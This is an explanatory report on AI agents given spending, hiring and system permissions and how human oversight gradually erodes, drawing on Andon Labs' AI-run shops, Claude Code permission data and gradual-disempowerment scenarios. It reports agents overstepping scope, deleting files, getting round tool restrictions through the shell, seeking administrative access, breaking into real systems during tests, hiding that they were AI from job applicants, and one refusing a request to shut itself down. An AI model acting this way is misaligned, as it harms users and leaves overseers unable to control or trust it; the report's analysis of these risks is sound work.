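# AI agents with broad financial and organisational permissions, and the gradual loss of human oversight

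## What AI agents, permissions and human oversight are

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payment accounts or software. For example, an agent can look up a supplier, write to it, wait for the reply and place an order, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Companies and individuals now let agents spend money and change systems, often without approving each step. Human oversight is people's ability to understand what an agent does, judge it, and stop or reverse it in time. Gradual loss of control is the decline of that ability through many small steps rather than a single takeover.

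Specialists do not agree on exactly what separates an agent from ordinary software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents by their common features, which are some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal set by a user. It adds that software agents are an old idea and that some follow fixed rules. This report is about agents that run on language models, which can take a vague instruction and work out the steps themselves.

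### A purchasing agent and its principal

Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent that finds suppliers of timber and hinges, agrees prices with them and pays their invoices. The furniture maker is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Long before AI, economists used the word "agent" for anyone who acts for somebody else, and they have studied what goes wrong when agent and principal want different things. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply this "principal-agent problem" to AI. They write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that similar problems arise when people give a system an incomplete objective. For example, if the furniture maker tells its agent only to cut the cost per hinge, the agent may choose a supplier whose hinges break.

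A permission is a technical or legal power that someone gives to an agent, such as spending money, signing a contract or altering a database. IMDA distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent from its autonomy, the degree to which it can choose when and how to act. An agent can have wide permissions but little autonomy, for example if it may pay any invoice but must follow a written procedure. A purchasing agent with a $500 budget and instructions to use its own judgement has more autonomy, but its permissions are narrow. Permissions can also carry limits. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically. The scheme in that paper separately records who owns the agent, so that a person is accountable for what it does.

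Delegation is the transfer of a decision from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. Agents can also delegate to people. The furniture maker delegates to its purchasing agent, which may pass the haggling to a specialised negotiating agent and ask a warehouse worker to count the stock. In a long chain, each agent may carry out a request that looks harmless, and a small misreading at the top is passed all the way down. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) reports that supply chain researchers increasingly treat decision authority as a continuum, in which the shares held by people and agents vary with the decision.

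An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its principal did not want. Suppose the purchasing agent signs a three-year contract to get a lower unit price. The sum is within its spending limit and the payment goes through, but nobody asked for three years. This is overreach, which means an action that goes beyond what the principal asked for, whether or not the permissions allow it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines whether agents use their authority in the way users expect, whereas earlier work had mostly examined how much authority users hand over.

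### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The Australian Government's *Key terms* sets out the three usual terms for a person's role in an agent's decisions. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot act until a person approves, so the purchasing agent drafts an order and a buyer releases it. With a human on the loop, the agent orders and pays by itself while the buyer watches and can step in. The Spanish government's portal datos.gob.es (2026) gives an example that fits this description, a banking system that blocks suspicious transactions, which an analyst can then review and release. With a human out of the loop, the agent works without anyone involved, although somebody may audit the results later.

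Real arrangements are often mixtures. On IMDA's four-step scale, one step requires human approval before any significant action, such as a payment, and the next requires it only at critical points, such as a payment above a preset amount. A company on the less strict step can truthfully say that it has a human in the loop. It can still say so after raising the preset amount from $1,000 to $20,000, though far fewer payments will then need a person's approval.

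The phrase is also ambiguous because, as *Principles into Practice*, a text on military uses of AI, points out, many people who speak of being "in the loop" never define which loop they mean. A manager who approves the list of suppliers once a year is in the loop for the choice of suppliers but not for individual orders. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute part of the confusion to the term's use in different fields. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents accidental harm. In autonomous weapons, that person authorises a grave action, and in machine learning, they give feedback that trains the system. The user of an AI agent may now have all three roles at once, while also trying to get work done.

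An automated check is a program or a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a person. The furniture maker might have one that rejects any invoice without a matching order. Such checks can be very useful, but they do not put a human in the loop.

### What effective oversight requires

Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change the system's behaviour or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation and the remedies (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it through (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

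For a company with a purchasing agent, it is more practical to break the first three into five requirements: information, time, competence, authority and the ability to reverse. The fourth remains a background assumption, which is not always safe. For example, a buyer whose bonus depends on quick orders may have all five and still let a bad order through.

Each requirement can fail while the company's right to switch the agent off stays exactly as it was.

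The buyer first needs information about what the agent has ordered and why. Even a complete log may be of little help, because Mitchell and colleagues describe a stream of plans, tool calls and messages that is dense, fast and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Agents also sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, so an agent's summary that reports no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

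If the agent sends 300 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check properly, the buyer faces fifteen hours of reading. The likely result is approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Moving the buyer onto the loop removes the queue, but a payment may then clear before anyone has looked at it. Boredom can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They count this as a failure of self-control, even if all the overseer's equipment works.

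An approver's competence is harder to see from outside. Mitchell and colleagues say an approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. If the furniture maker's last experienced timber buyer has retired and nobody has negotiated by hand since, the person at the screen can still stop the agent but has no good way to tell when they should.

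An overseer may have authority in name only. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that does not work. In an office, the defect is perhaps more often organisational. A junior clerk may have a reject button but a superior who overrules every rejection, or the clerk's command may stop the purchasing agent but not the negotiating agents to which that agent has already passed the work.

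IMDA lists payments, sent messages and permanent deletions among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval. Switching off the purchasing agent does not recover the money it has spent or cancel the contracts it has signed. If the stock records and the production plan both depend on the agent, switching it off may also stop the factory.

An agent is effectively uncontrollable when people are still legally allowed to stop it but can no longer do so in time or without unbearable losses. The agent need not resist or deceive anyone. Control is a matter of degree. Poor information does less damage where mistakes are easy to undo, and a company may be able to control its agent's small orders but not its long contracts. Deciding which losses are bearable also takes judgement, since a week without deliveries could ruin a small workshop but only inconvenience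 a large chain.

Having people watch everything would not solve the problem either because, as IMDA acknowledges, continuous oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. Managers of human staff face a similar limit, the "span of control", which is the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number will depend on the task and on how serious an error would be.

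### Gradual and sudden loss of control

Much writing about AI risk has dealt with a sudden loss of control, in which a very capable system escapes or overpowers the people in charge of it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, contrasts this sudden loss, where a single AI's actions lead fairly directly to catastrophe, with a gradual loss that nobody intends. Many agents contribute to the gradual kind, and the harm comes from feedback and accumulation, so investigators may find no single decision to blame.

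"Gradual" describes how the dependence builds up, but the damage can still be abrupt. Chin's precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices plunged and rebounded within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Automated trading, which had taken years to adopt, drove much of the fall. The precedent is imperfect, since prices recovered and nobody lost their autonomy, but it shows people building a system slowly and then finding it too fast for them.

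### How the idea developed

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential early account of how humans could gradually lose control. Christiano doubted the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In his first scenario, society relies increasingly on machine learning, which is good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and much less good at pursuing what they care about, such as preventing crime. The measured goals increasingly shape events, and there may be no discrete point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his second, more abrupt scenario, systems that seek influence make themselves useful for years, then fail together in a crisis. He also imagined a quieter ending, in which leaders keep their "nominal authority" but one day find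 that the institutions beneath them no longer follow their orders. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that once people have handed their work to a vast number of AI workers, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change.

Two years after the essay, Andrew Critch (2021) set the story in companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Firms adopt software that manages staff, then automate whole departments and begin to trade mostly with one another. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Critch told three versions of the story, varying whether managers or engineers are automated first and whether banks keep up, and all three ended the same way. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to happen regardless of who carries out each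 step. Correcting or shutting down one company's system would therefore not be enough to prevent the outcome.

The story does not make clear why a board would lose track of what its firm's software is doing if the software faithfully served shareholders. The board's own instructions could be the cause. Regular check-ins take time, and once rival firms have dropped theirs, the board could tell its software to stop checking in.

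*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) included the gradual loss of human oversight among the dangers of AI. Its authors expected complete reliance on AI to come from a "gradual slide into dependence" more than from a violent coup, as people hand over one function after another for convenience. In one of their fictional scenarios, military leaders stress for years the importance of keeping a human in the loop, but phase out human involvement anyway.

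Two papers in 2025 then focused on the gradual route. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed human labour and thought. Their thesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people could permanently lose influence over all three as AI replaces them in each. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list an "erosion of control" beside two faster routes: a person deliberately releasing a dangerous agent, and automated AI research advancing faster than its safeguards. In their account, control erodes through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", starting with agents that write emails and ending with agents that run supply chains.

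Accounts differ on what would prevent this. Christiano describes what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that even success would not be enough. The furniture maker example suggests that Kulveit's group is at least partly right, because a perfectly obedient purchasing agent would still leave the company without experienced buyers. But an obedient agent would also answer honestly if the board asked what it was losing, whereas the board members in Critch's scenario do not get an honest answer. These texts are all arguments and scenarios, and none measures how far the process has gone. Christiano himself warned that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

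Applied to a single company, the argument is that the furniture maker gives its agent a narrow permission and widens it when the agent does well. Checking each order now seems to cost more than it saves, so managers take people out of more decisions. The remaining reviewers approve orders without reading them, and the company replaces them with automated checks. Its suppliers also use agents, so the agents settle prices and terms in exchanges that no person follows, and an error or a tacit price-fixing arrangement can spread from one agent to the next. By this time staff, contracts and software are all organised around the agents, and taking the authority back costs more than leaving it in place. Each step is a claim about how companies and people behave, and any of these claims could be wrong. A furniture maker that keeps two human buyers practised at the job and limits what the agent can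 spend without approval might never get past the second step, where managers take people out of more decisions.

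## What agents may do with money and staff, and how their permissions widen

Companies have already given real agents wider powers than the furniture maker's invented purchasing agent has. Agents now spend money, sign contracts, hire and direct staff, change computer systems and start other agents. Mistakes can do more harm with some of these powers than with others. A bad contract can do more financial damage than a bad purchase because it can keep costing money for years. A decision about staff affects someone's livelihood. An agent that can change a system may be able to change its own permissions, and one that can start other agents can do a great deal with a single approval.

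Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see what goes wrong. Its tests provide unusually detailed examples of the first three powers. Evidence on the other two comes mostly from coding agents, which write software and run commands on their users' computers.

### Project Vend

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let Andon Labs set up a tiny shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic, it could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and change prices at the checkout. Its email tool could not send real emails. Messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling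 the agent and also sent people to fill the shelves. Claudius could therefore change prices itself, but all its purchases went through people who could presumably have refused them.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius, but that an AI manager "won't have to be perfect to be adopted" and would only need to be competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases.

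Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven such vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of a little over $14,000. The agents made all the business decisions. One sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and, during the same promotion, agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a question about the finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Another agent created its own board of directors and appointed a customer as chairman.

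People still did more of the work than the phrase "all business decisions" suggests. Andon Labs staff handled refunds by hand, helped with orders and restocking, and read almost every conversation with customers. A human reviewer stopped an email in which an agent offered to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even with regular help, none of the agents made a meaningful profit.

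Their permissions still grew. Employees outside San Francisco felt left out, so Anthropic gave Claudius new machines in New York and London. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that the business might seem unready to expand abroad, since it wasn't reliably profitable. The Decoder reports that newer models and a more complex software set-up later steadied the business, which became profitable. But Claudius got its new shops because people liked having it around, whereas the company in the furniture maker's story widens a permission because its agent has done well.

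Good results in one office also didn't guarantee good results in another. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent running their own machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Andon Market

By then the vending machines had started "to become a bit boring", Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave it to an agent called Luna, also built on a Claude model. The only conditions, SFist (2026) reports, were that Luna spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, though the founders did not expect a profit. Otherwise Luna could "do whatever it wanted with it", according to Andon Labs' launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

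The shop opened in April 2026. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the agent, Luna, had a corporate card and internet access, and that it designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's first weeks, mentions that it also made deals to sell local artists' work on consignment.

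Luna also hired the staff. It advertised on a job site, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless applicants asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". Its permissions allowed all of this, as well as some choices that were merely odd. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on sale, and it tried to hire a painter who was in Afghanistan.

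In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it needed sign-off from Andon Labs for changes to opening hours, large capital spending and shifts in policy. This is the agent's own account, and it may conflict with The Next Web's statement that Luna set the hours. Luna also said it was too cautious at first about prices and stock, until someone at Andon Labs told it to make the call and not "defer everything". If that is accurate, Andon Labs asked the agent to refer fewer decisions to people.

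Andon Labs also remained the workers' legal employer and guaranteed their pay. Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

In August 2026 the company announced that Luna had dismissed a worker, to its knowledge the first time an AI boss had fired anyone. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's staff handbook prescribed a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, but Luna no longer had the handbook in its memory, and the lateness continued for weeks. Luna recommended parting ways only after Andon Labs prompted it to do "a deep memory search" for the rules and to consider whether the worker was really the right fit. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna thought a conversation would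 be best, which meant a conversation with a human.

Accounts differ on what happened in the months before. The Next Web writes that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, whereas LobsterBlog, a commentary blog, says Andon Labs' agents let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. The blog also claims that the agent first recommended a formal warning and moved to dismissal only after a manager made clear that they wanted it. On that version, a human effectively made the decision. Even on the company's version, the prompt made the expected answer fairly clear. Andon Labs says that the most advanced models from other developers reached the same verdict when it replayed the scenario, but this does not show whether any of them would have acted unprompted.

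The episode does show a long gap in supervision. Petersson said a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier. Andon Labs could have dismissed the worker at any time, although as an experimenter it had a reason to wait. One of Luna's remaining employees told Pirate Wires that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity".

A smaller incident shows more clearly how permissions were divided in the shop. In June, two members of a Boston hospital's psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. Andon Labs had kept the power to overrule Luna, but nobody had authorised staff to take cash or cards, so the employee behind the counter could not sell them anything. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, and the mugs they finally received were broken.

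### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, which began operating on 18 April 2026 (Business Today, 2026). An agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, set the menu prices, hired staff, managed the accounts and applied for food permits. Andon Labs secured the lease and provided the money, and human baristas make the coffee. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reports that the company told Mona to ask for help only when necessary. This leaves the agent to judge when to involve a person.

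Mona made some of the same purchasing mistakes as Luna. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own post about an order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas mostly noticed the mistakes after the goods had arrived, and they put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

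The contracts are more serious. Mona arranged the utilities and made agreements with suppliers of baked goods. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* reports that Mona also signed a three-year electricity contract. The café's initial budget was a little over $21,000, according to UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns*, and much of that went on setting up. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that less than $5,000 was left, against sales of more than $5,700 since the opening. So an agent with a few thousand dollars had made a commitment that could outlast the business. The contract may have been a good one, and nothing suggests that Andon Labs objected. But a budget limits only current spending, and whoever sets it may overlook the agent's ability to commit to future payments.

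Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", which is true of most daily choices but much less true of those that would be hardest to undo. People picked the premises, employed the Californian staff, reviewed the dismissal and put up the capital, though the electricity contract seems to be an exception. Andon Labs is also an unusual principal, because it expects to lose money, publishes its agents' mistakes and monitors them closely as its line of business. An ordinary company that copied the arrangement would have a strong incentive to spend less on monitoring. Such companies may soon be able to copy it, because Andon Labs said in September that it was opening its platform to others.

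### How users widen permissions

The Andon Labs experiments show what permissions a company may grant deliberately and all at once. Most permissions probably widen less deliberately, and the best figures on this concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command that might do harm. The user can approve the command once or create an "allow-rule", a standing approval for every command that fits a pattern. The user can also turn off all the prompts, which is called bypass mode.

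In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its agents. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises the favourable reading, which is that people learn to trust the agent and also to judge better when to step in. In this report's terms, they move from being in the loop to on the loop.

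That reading is plausible. People who interrupt more often are evidently still paying attention, and the study found that most of the agents' actions were low-risk and reversible, so approving each one would often be a waste of time. But an interruption does little good if it comes after the damage, and the figures do not measure how many of the uninterrupted turns should have been interrupted. There may also be a selection effect. People who distrust agents probably stop using them early, which would make the remaining users seem to have grown more trusting than they did.

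Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave data on the settings people choose. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that can do almost anything on a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower in practice, because a Python program can delete files too. 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

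Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that users had already given up on the prompts. Still, the numbers record what people did with their settings, which makes them better evidence than a survey of what people say they do. The new check also partly reverses the widening of permissions, because it suspends the broadest allow-rules while it runs, so some users who had allowed every action now have some of those actions checked again.

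People may approve so much in advance because they trust the tool, get used to the requests or want to work faster. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time, and more than half were more willing to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. One interviewee worried a good deal about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all rather similar. Another said that approving something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. These were volunteers describing themselves, so carelessness is probably more common than they reported.

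Even so, about 62% of the same people would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant root access, meaning full control of the machine. Salerno and colleagues also found that almost everyone was comfortable with read-only access to files. Users seem to resist wider permissions most where they can picture the harm. But a broad rule may allow something that the user who set it would have refused if asked directly. For example, someone who would never knowingly let an agent read a password file may well have approved every Python program, including one that reads it.

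A standing permission also tends to remain in force after the task that prompted it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a dense script, and one of the answers it offered was to stop asking about that editing command in future. A user in a hurry could choose that answer to get the word changed, and so also approve many later edits to other files. In another case from the study, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

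Nothing comparable pushes users to narrow permissions. A user can widen a permission with one click in a moment of irritation, but to narrow it again they have to remember that it exists and find the setting. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. The furniture maker, for example, might raise a spending limit during the Christmas rush and forget to lower it in January.

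### Doing more than anyone asked

Wide permissions matter more because agents often use more access than a task requires. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. They excluded cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any damage.

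In 76 reports the agent pursued a different goal from the one it was given, for example by deleting files that the user wanted archived. In 50 it understood the task but exceeded its scope. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code. Among the reports of harm or attack, 42% involved something outside the project, such as system files or personal documents. In 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the data, some or all of it was unrecoverable.

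These figures don't measure how often agents do such things, because people post about disasters and not about sessions where nothing went wrong. They are more useful for identifying causes. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without approval. In 77, the product restricted the agent's built-in tools, but the agent could get around the restriction through the shell. For example, an agent that could not open a file with its reading tool printed the file with a shell command. The person who set the restriction had good reason to think it blocked all access to the file, but it applied only to the reading tool.

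Agents can also overreach without breaking any restriction. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others as well. A second interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between rejecting a particular command and rejecting the whole approach, which current products mostly fail to do. An agent built to look for alternatives will tend to treat a refusal as applying only to the command.

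Sometimes an agent overreaches by trying to get more power. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked both actions. The agent need not have had any hostile intention in either case, since the wider permissions and the public site would each have got the job done. The people who made the requests would surely have refused these actions, but they had not thought to rule them out beforehand.

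Permissions can also widen without anyone granting them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Although part of the fault was human, Anthropic, which published the assessment, judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. An instruction to break into a system is harmless in a sealed test but serious outside one, so the scope of the permission depended on a network connection that the testers believed was closed. A model could have exposed the mistake by stopping to ask.

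### Agents that delegate to agents

Larger operations increasingly use several agents. Lichtenberg describes Andon Labs' shops and cafés as having a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. Coding agents also start sub-agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.

Even a short chain of delegation can produce a commitment that nobody can honour. Luna's voice agent, Wren, promised a journalist from Sherwood News that Luna would call back, but Luna can only receive calls. When the journalist brought this up, Luna blamed the way it had briefed Wren. Andon Labs had authorised a shop that answers the phone, and Luna had instructed Wren to answer it, but nobody had authorised the promise. This mattered little here, but if Wren had promised a refund or a delivery date, a customer might have relied on it.

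Instructions can get lost as one agent passes work to another. A technical limit, such as a cap on a payment card, applies whether or not the agent remembers it. A limit that exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions has to be passed on at every hand-off. If the furniture maker tells its purchasing agent never to sign for longer than a year, the negotiating agent further down may never receive the rule. Even a single agent can lose an instruction. Zhong and colleagues count 28 reports in which a user's instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory when the software compressed a long session, and something similar evidently happened to Luna's handbook. A chain of hand-offs can be noticeably unreliable even when each one is quite reliable. Suppose that each hand-off preserves a given instruction 98% of the time and that failures are independent. After ten hand-offs,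 the chance that the instruction is still there is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The real rate is unknown and surely varies.

The person at the top also sees less when an agent delegates work to sub-agents. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study said of sub-agents that "you can't really perceive" what they are doing or which instructions they are following. One approval may cover far more than it seems to. If a developer approves a plan and the agent divides it among five sub-agents that run 40 commands each, the developer has in a sense authorised 200 actions, but would struggle to say what any one of them was for.

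One possible remedy is a supervising agent. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius got a chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. According to Learn Anthropic, a site that carries a version of the phase-two report, Seymour Cash reduced discounts by 80% and giveaways by half. It also approved eight requests for refunds or store credit for every one it denied, so the generosity had partly moved to refunds and credit. Anthropic had warned after the first phase that agents based on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, and a supervisor with the same inclinations as its subordinate is a weak check on it. In another respect the hierarchy worked well. In one deployment with a chief executive and two operations agents, Andon Labs saw no attempt in months to overrule or sidestep the executive's decisions. This is reassuring evidence of obedience, but the logs would look the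 same if the agents were obeying poor decisions.

The chain can also fail at the top, if an agent misjudges whose instructions count. When *Fortune* staff tested one of Andon Labs' agents, an editor sent it a forged letter on hotel letterhead, and it rejected the request. It also refused when another staff member asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Refusing a customer is sensible, since otherwise anyone who could message the agent could close the business. It would be alarming if the agent refused the company's owner in the same way, but it may be unable to tell an owner from a customer in a chat. The agent that made a customer chairman of its board had already made this kind of mistake.

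## Why organisations remove people from decisions

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent sends 300 orders a day to a buyer for approval. Whether the company should go on paying for these checks depends on five quantities. Let p be the chance that an order is harmful, d the share of harmful orders that the buyer catches, and L what a harmful order costs the company. Checking one order then prevents an average loss of p × d × L. The check itself costs c, the price of the buyer's time, plus v, the cost of delay, such as a discount that expires while the order is waiting. Review pays when

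p × d × L > c + v

### A check that costs more than it saves

Suppose one order in a thousand is harmful, the buyer catches half of the harmful orders, and each one that goes through costs the company $2,000. A check then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $1.00. If the buyer needs three minutes per order and costs $30 an hour, a check costs $1.50. Even if the delay costs nothing, the company loses an average of 50 cents on every check, so it stops checking and saves $150 a day.

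Now suppose that each harmful order also does $10,000 of damage to people outside the company, perhaps because cheap hinges break and injure someone. A check then prevents $6.00 of harm on average, four times what it costs. The company still drops it, because $5.00 of that benefit goes to other people. Economists call such harm an externality, and it can arise without anyone miscalculating or behaving recklessly. If liability rules made the company pay for more than a tenth of the outside damage, its own loss from each harmful order would exceed $3,000 and it would keep the check.

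Removing the buyer can also be the right choice for society. If waiting costs $5.00 per order, each check costs $6.50 in total but prevents only $6.00 of harm.

A real manager would struggle to estimate these numbers. The accounts show the buyer's salary but not the losses the buyer prevented. Experience is also a poor guide to rare events. Suppose 0.3% of orders are harmful, which makes a check worth $3.00 to the company, twice its cost. There is still about a 22% chance that none of the first 500 orders is harmful (0.997^500), and a manager who sees that record could reasonably conclude that the checks waste money. The catch rate is just as uncertain. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers caught less than 14% of dangerous commands, and at that rate a check in the original example would save only 27 cents.

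An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 million have the same average cost, but the larger loss could bankrupt the furniture maker, so a cautious owner would pay extra to avoid it. But a bankrupt company cannot pay for damage beyond what it owns, so others bear the rest, and the owner has less reason to worry about that part.

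### When a rival drops review

The calculation so far leaves out competitors. Suppose two furniture makers each earn 10 while both have people checking their agents' orders. A firm that drops these checks saves 2. If its rival keeps them, it can also charge less and take 1 of the rival's earnings. But each firm that drops the checks causes harm of 4. The firms' best choice depends on who bears that harm.

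| | The two firms share all harm equally | Each firm bears the harm it causes | Outsiders bear all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| Only A drops review | A 11, B 7 | A 9, B 9 | A 13, B 9 |
| Both drop review | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 8 | A 12, B 12 |

The firms might share the harm if, for example, a scandal at one of them put customers off the whole trade. Firm A then gains 3 by dropping review and loses 2, its half of the harm, so it ends with 11 if B keeps review. If B has already dropped it, A gets 7 by keeping review and 8 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and end at 8, although both would have preferred to stay at 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

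If each firm has to pay for all the harm it causes, A earns 9 by dropping review alone, less than the 10 it earns when both firms keep it. If B has dropped review, A earns 9 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it too. A therefore earns more by keeping review whatever B does. The firms' combined earnings are still 18 if one drops review and 16 if both do, so the total damage is the same as before, but the firm that drops review now bears the damage it causes.

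The tipping point between these two cases comes when a firm bears three quarters of the harm it causes. If its share is s, it gains from dropping review as long as 3 is more than 4s. If it had no customers to win from its rival, the tipping point would be one half, so competition raises the amount of liability needed to keep people involved. The problem gets worse with more firms. If ten firms share all harm equally, a firm that drops review bears only 0.4 of the 4 in harm it causes.

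When outsiders bear the harm, both firms end at 12 instead of 10 and have no reason to regret it, while outsiders lose 8. An industry agreement would do little here, since the firms would gain nothing by signing one. It might help if the companies were stuck in a race they would like to leave, which is how writers on AI often describe them.

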